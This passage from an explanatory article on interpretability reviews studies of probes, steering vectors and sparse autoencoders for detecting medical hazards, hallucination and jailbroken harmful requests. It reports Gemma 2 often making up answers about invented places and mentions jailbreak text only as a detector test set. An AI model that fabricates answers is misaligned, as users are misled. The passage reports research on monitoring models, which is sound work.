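The physicians' labels supply the new information in such a repair. Reading activations adds something only if it works better than a text classifier trained on the same labels, and judging whether it would work in a clinic requires real messages. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tested trained text classifiers on 2,000 messages from Medicaid patients, 165 of which contained hazards. The classifiers reached AUCs of only 0.56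 to 0.61.

None of those classifiers was a probe on a language model's activations, so a probe might do better. But the results give reason to doubt that 0.982 would carry over. Real messages also contained colloquialisms more often than the physician-scripted ones in that study (59.1% compared with 19.5%).

The study also shows that an alarm can leave clinicians with many messages to review and still miss hazards. One screening system flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages for review. It caught 85.5% of hazards and missed 12 hazards per 1,000 messages. Flagging 729 messages at random would have caught about 73% of the hazards.

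When no person is available to respond to an alarm, the system needs a good automatic response. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used probes to detect corrupted information while language models worked through chains of arithmetic. Asking the model again after an alarm, or replacing the suspect earlier result, broke correct answers about as often as it fixed wrong ones. Having the model try several continuations and choosing among them worked better, fixing four answers and breaking none on one model, though four is too few to say much. The probes detected the corruption almost perfectly, but this didn't help predict whether the final answer would be wrong. A model can recover from a bad input, and intervening after it has recovered can only make a correct answer wrong.

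### Why a direction that detects may not control

Steering with a probe's direction assumes that the model itself uses that direction. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues tested this assumption in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) on Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model from Google. They asked it about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones. A probe could tell the two apart perfectly (AUC 1.000), yet the model often made up answers about the invented things.

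They then steered along a second direction, the average difference in activations between invented and real things. This direction also separated the questions perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. They built another direction from the model's output weights to favour cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". Steering along it cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

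They compared the directions that detect with one that produces refusals by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.12 for the direction based on cautious words and −0.06 for the average difference. Rotating the cautious-words direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction gave a more useful vector. The model then refused 73% of one category of invented things and 60% of another, and wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real things. Unlike the best result of Basu and colleagues, these figures come from new questions and include false alarms.

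Galeone and colleagues found that the angle doesn't predict which behaviours a developer can steer. Many different directions can detect the same property, so a small cosine may only mean that the researchers picked the wrong direction. In one case, a model asked for JSON, a data format, always wrapped it in unwanted formatting marks. A single direction both detected the marks and removed them from every answer, while 100 random directions had no effect. Adding an instruction to the prompt also worked every time, so a developer wouldn't have needed steering to fix this fault.

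### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Basu and colleagues tried a more safety-focused prompt on Steerling-8B but not on Qwen, where steering had some success. A broader comparison suggests that this was an important omission. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had two sizes of Gemma 2 answer ordinary instructions while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They did this for 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

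$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected the concept in a text. The table gives averages over the models and layers. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect the concept and steer the model.

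| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled data raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157. ReFT-r1 steered much better, probably because it was trained to produce the desired text. Counting words alone gave a detection score of 0.914, which is another reason to be cautious about the probe's performance on the medical messages.

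With all the steering methods, the models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, so their scores don't have the medical study's problem with held-out data. But they measured whether a method can make a model mention a topic, such as a bridge, not whether it can correct an error.

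Jørgensen and Hansen replied in their subtitle that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines". In their experiments on the larger Gemma model, autoencoders scored close to the original benchmark's LoRA result, far above the earlier autoencoder score but still below prompting.

Wu and colleagues began with a list of concepts and automatic labels for the features, and tested whether each feature could produce the concept on its label. They accept that poor labels explain some of the weak results. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches. Their result shows that some features steer well when they are labelled properly.

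Some of the improvement also came from simpler concepts, since prompting scored higher on the new labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen say that they chose a steering strength for each feature and that the original study used one for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so the way the strength was chosen probably doesn't explain the difference.

The original test is closer to the problem faced by a developer with a particular fault to fix. She can't choose from the 50 features that work best, because she needs one that controls her fault, and the autoencoder may not have learned it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

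### Autoencoders for detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method, but on a task that involved no steering. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful user requests, even those containing a "jailbreak", text meant to get around the model's safety training. They trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They had expected detectors that used autoencoder features to work better on the new data, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to learn a shortcut.

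An ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data well. One that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

One possible reason is that the autoencoders had not learned the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't help much.

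The team decided to give lower priority to research on improving autoencoders because of several disappointing results, including those of Wu and colleagues. It still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

In an example from the project itself, the researchers were looking at which autoencoder features best separated harmful from harmless requests when they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a request was harmless. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final detectors. The autoencoder may therefore have contributed to the probe's excellent score, even though the probe outperformed it, but the researchers don't report how a probe trained on the uncorrected data would have done.

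Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using only probes, unless they had read through the data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simple methods without autoencoders to find similar faults in datasets. One method is to run a probe over a large body of ordinary text and read the passages where it responds most strongly. That might also show whether the probe on the medical messages was responding to danger or to the way a physician writes.
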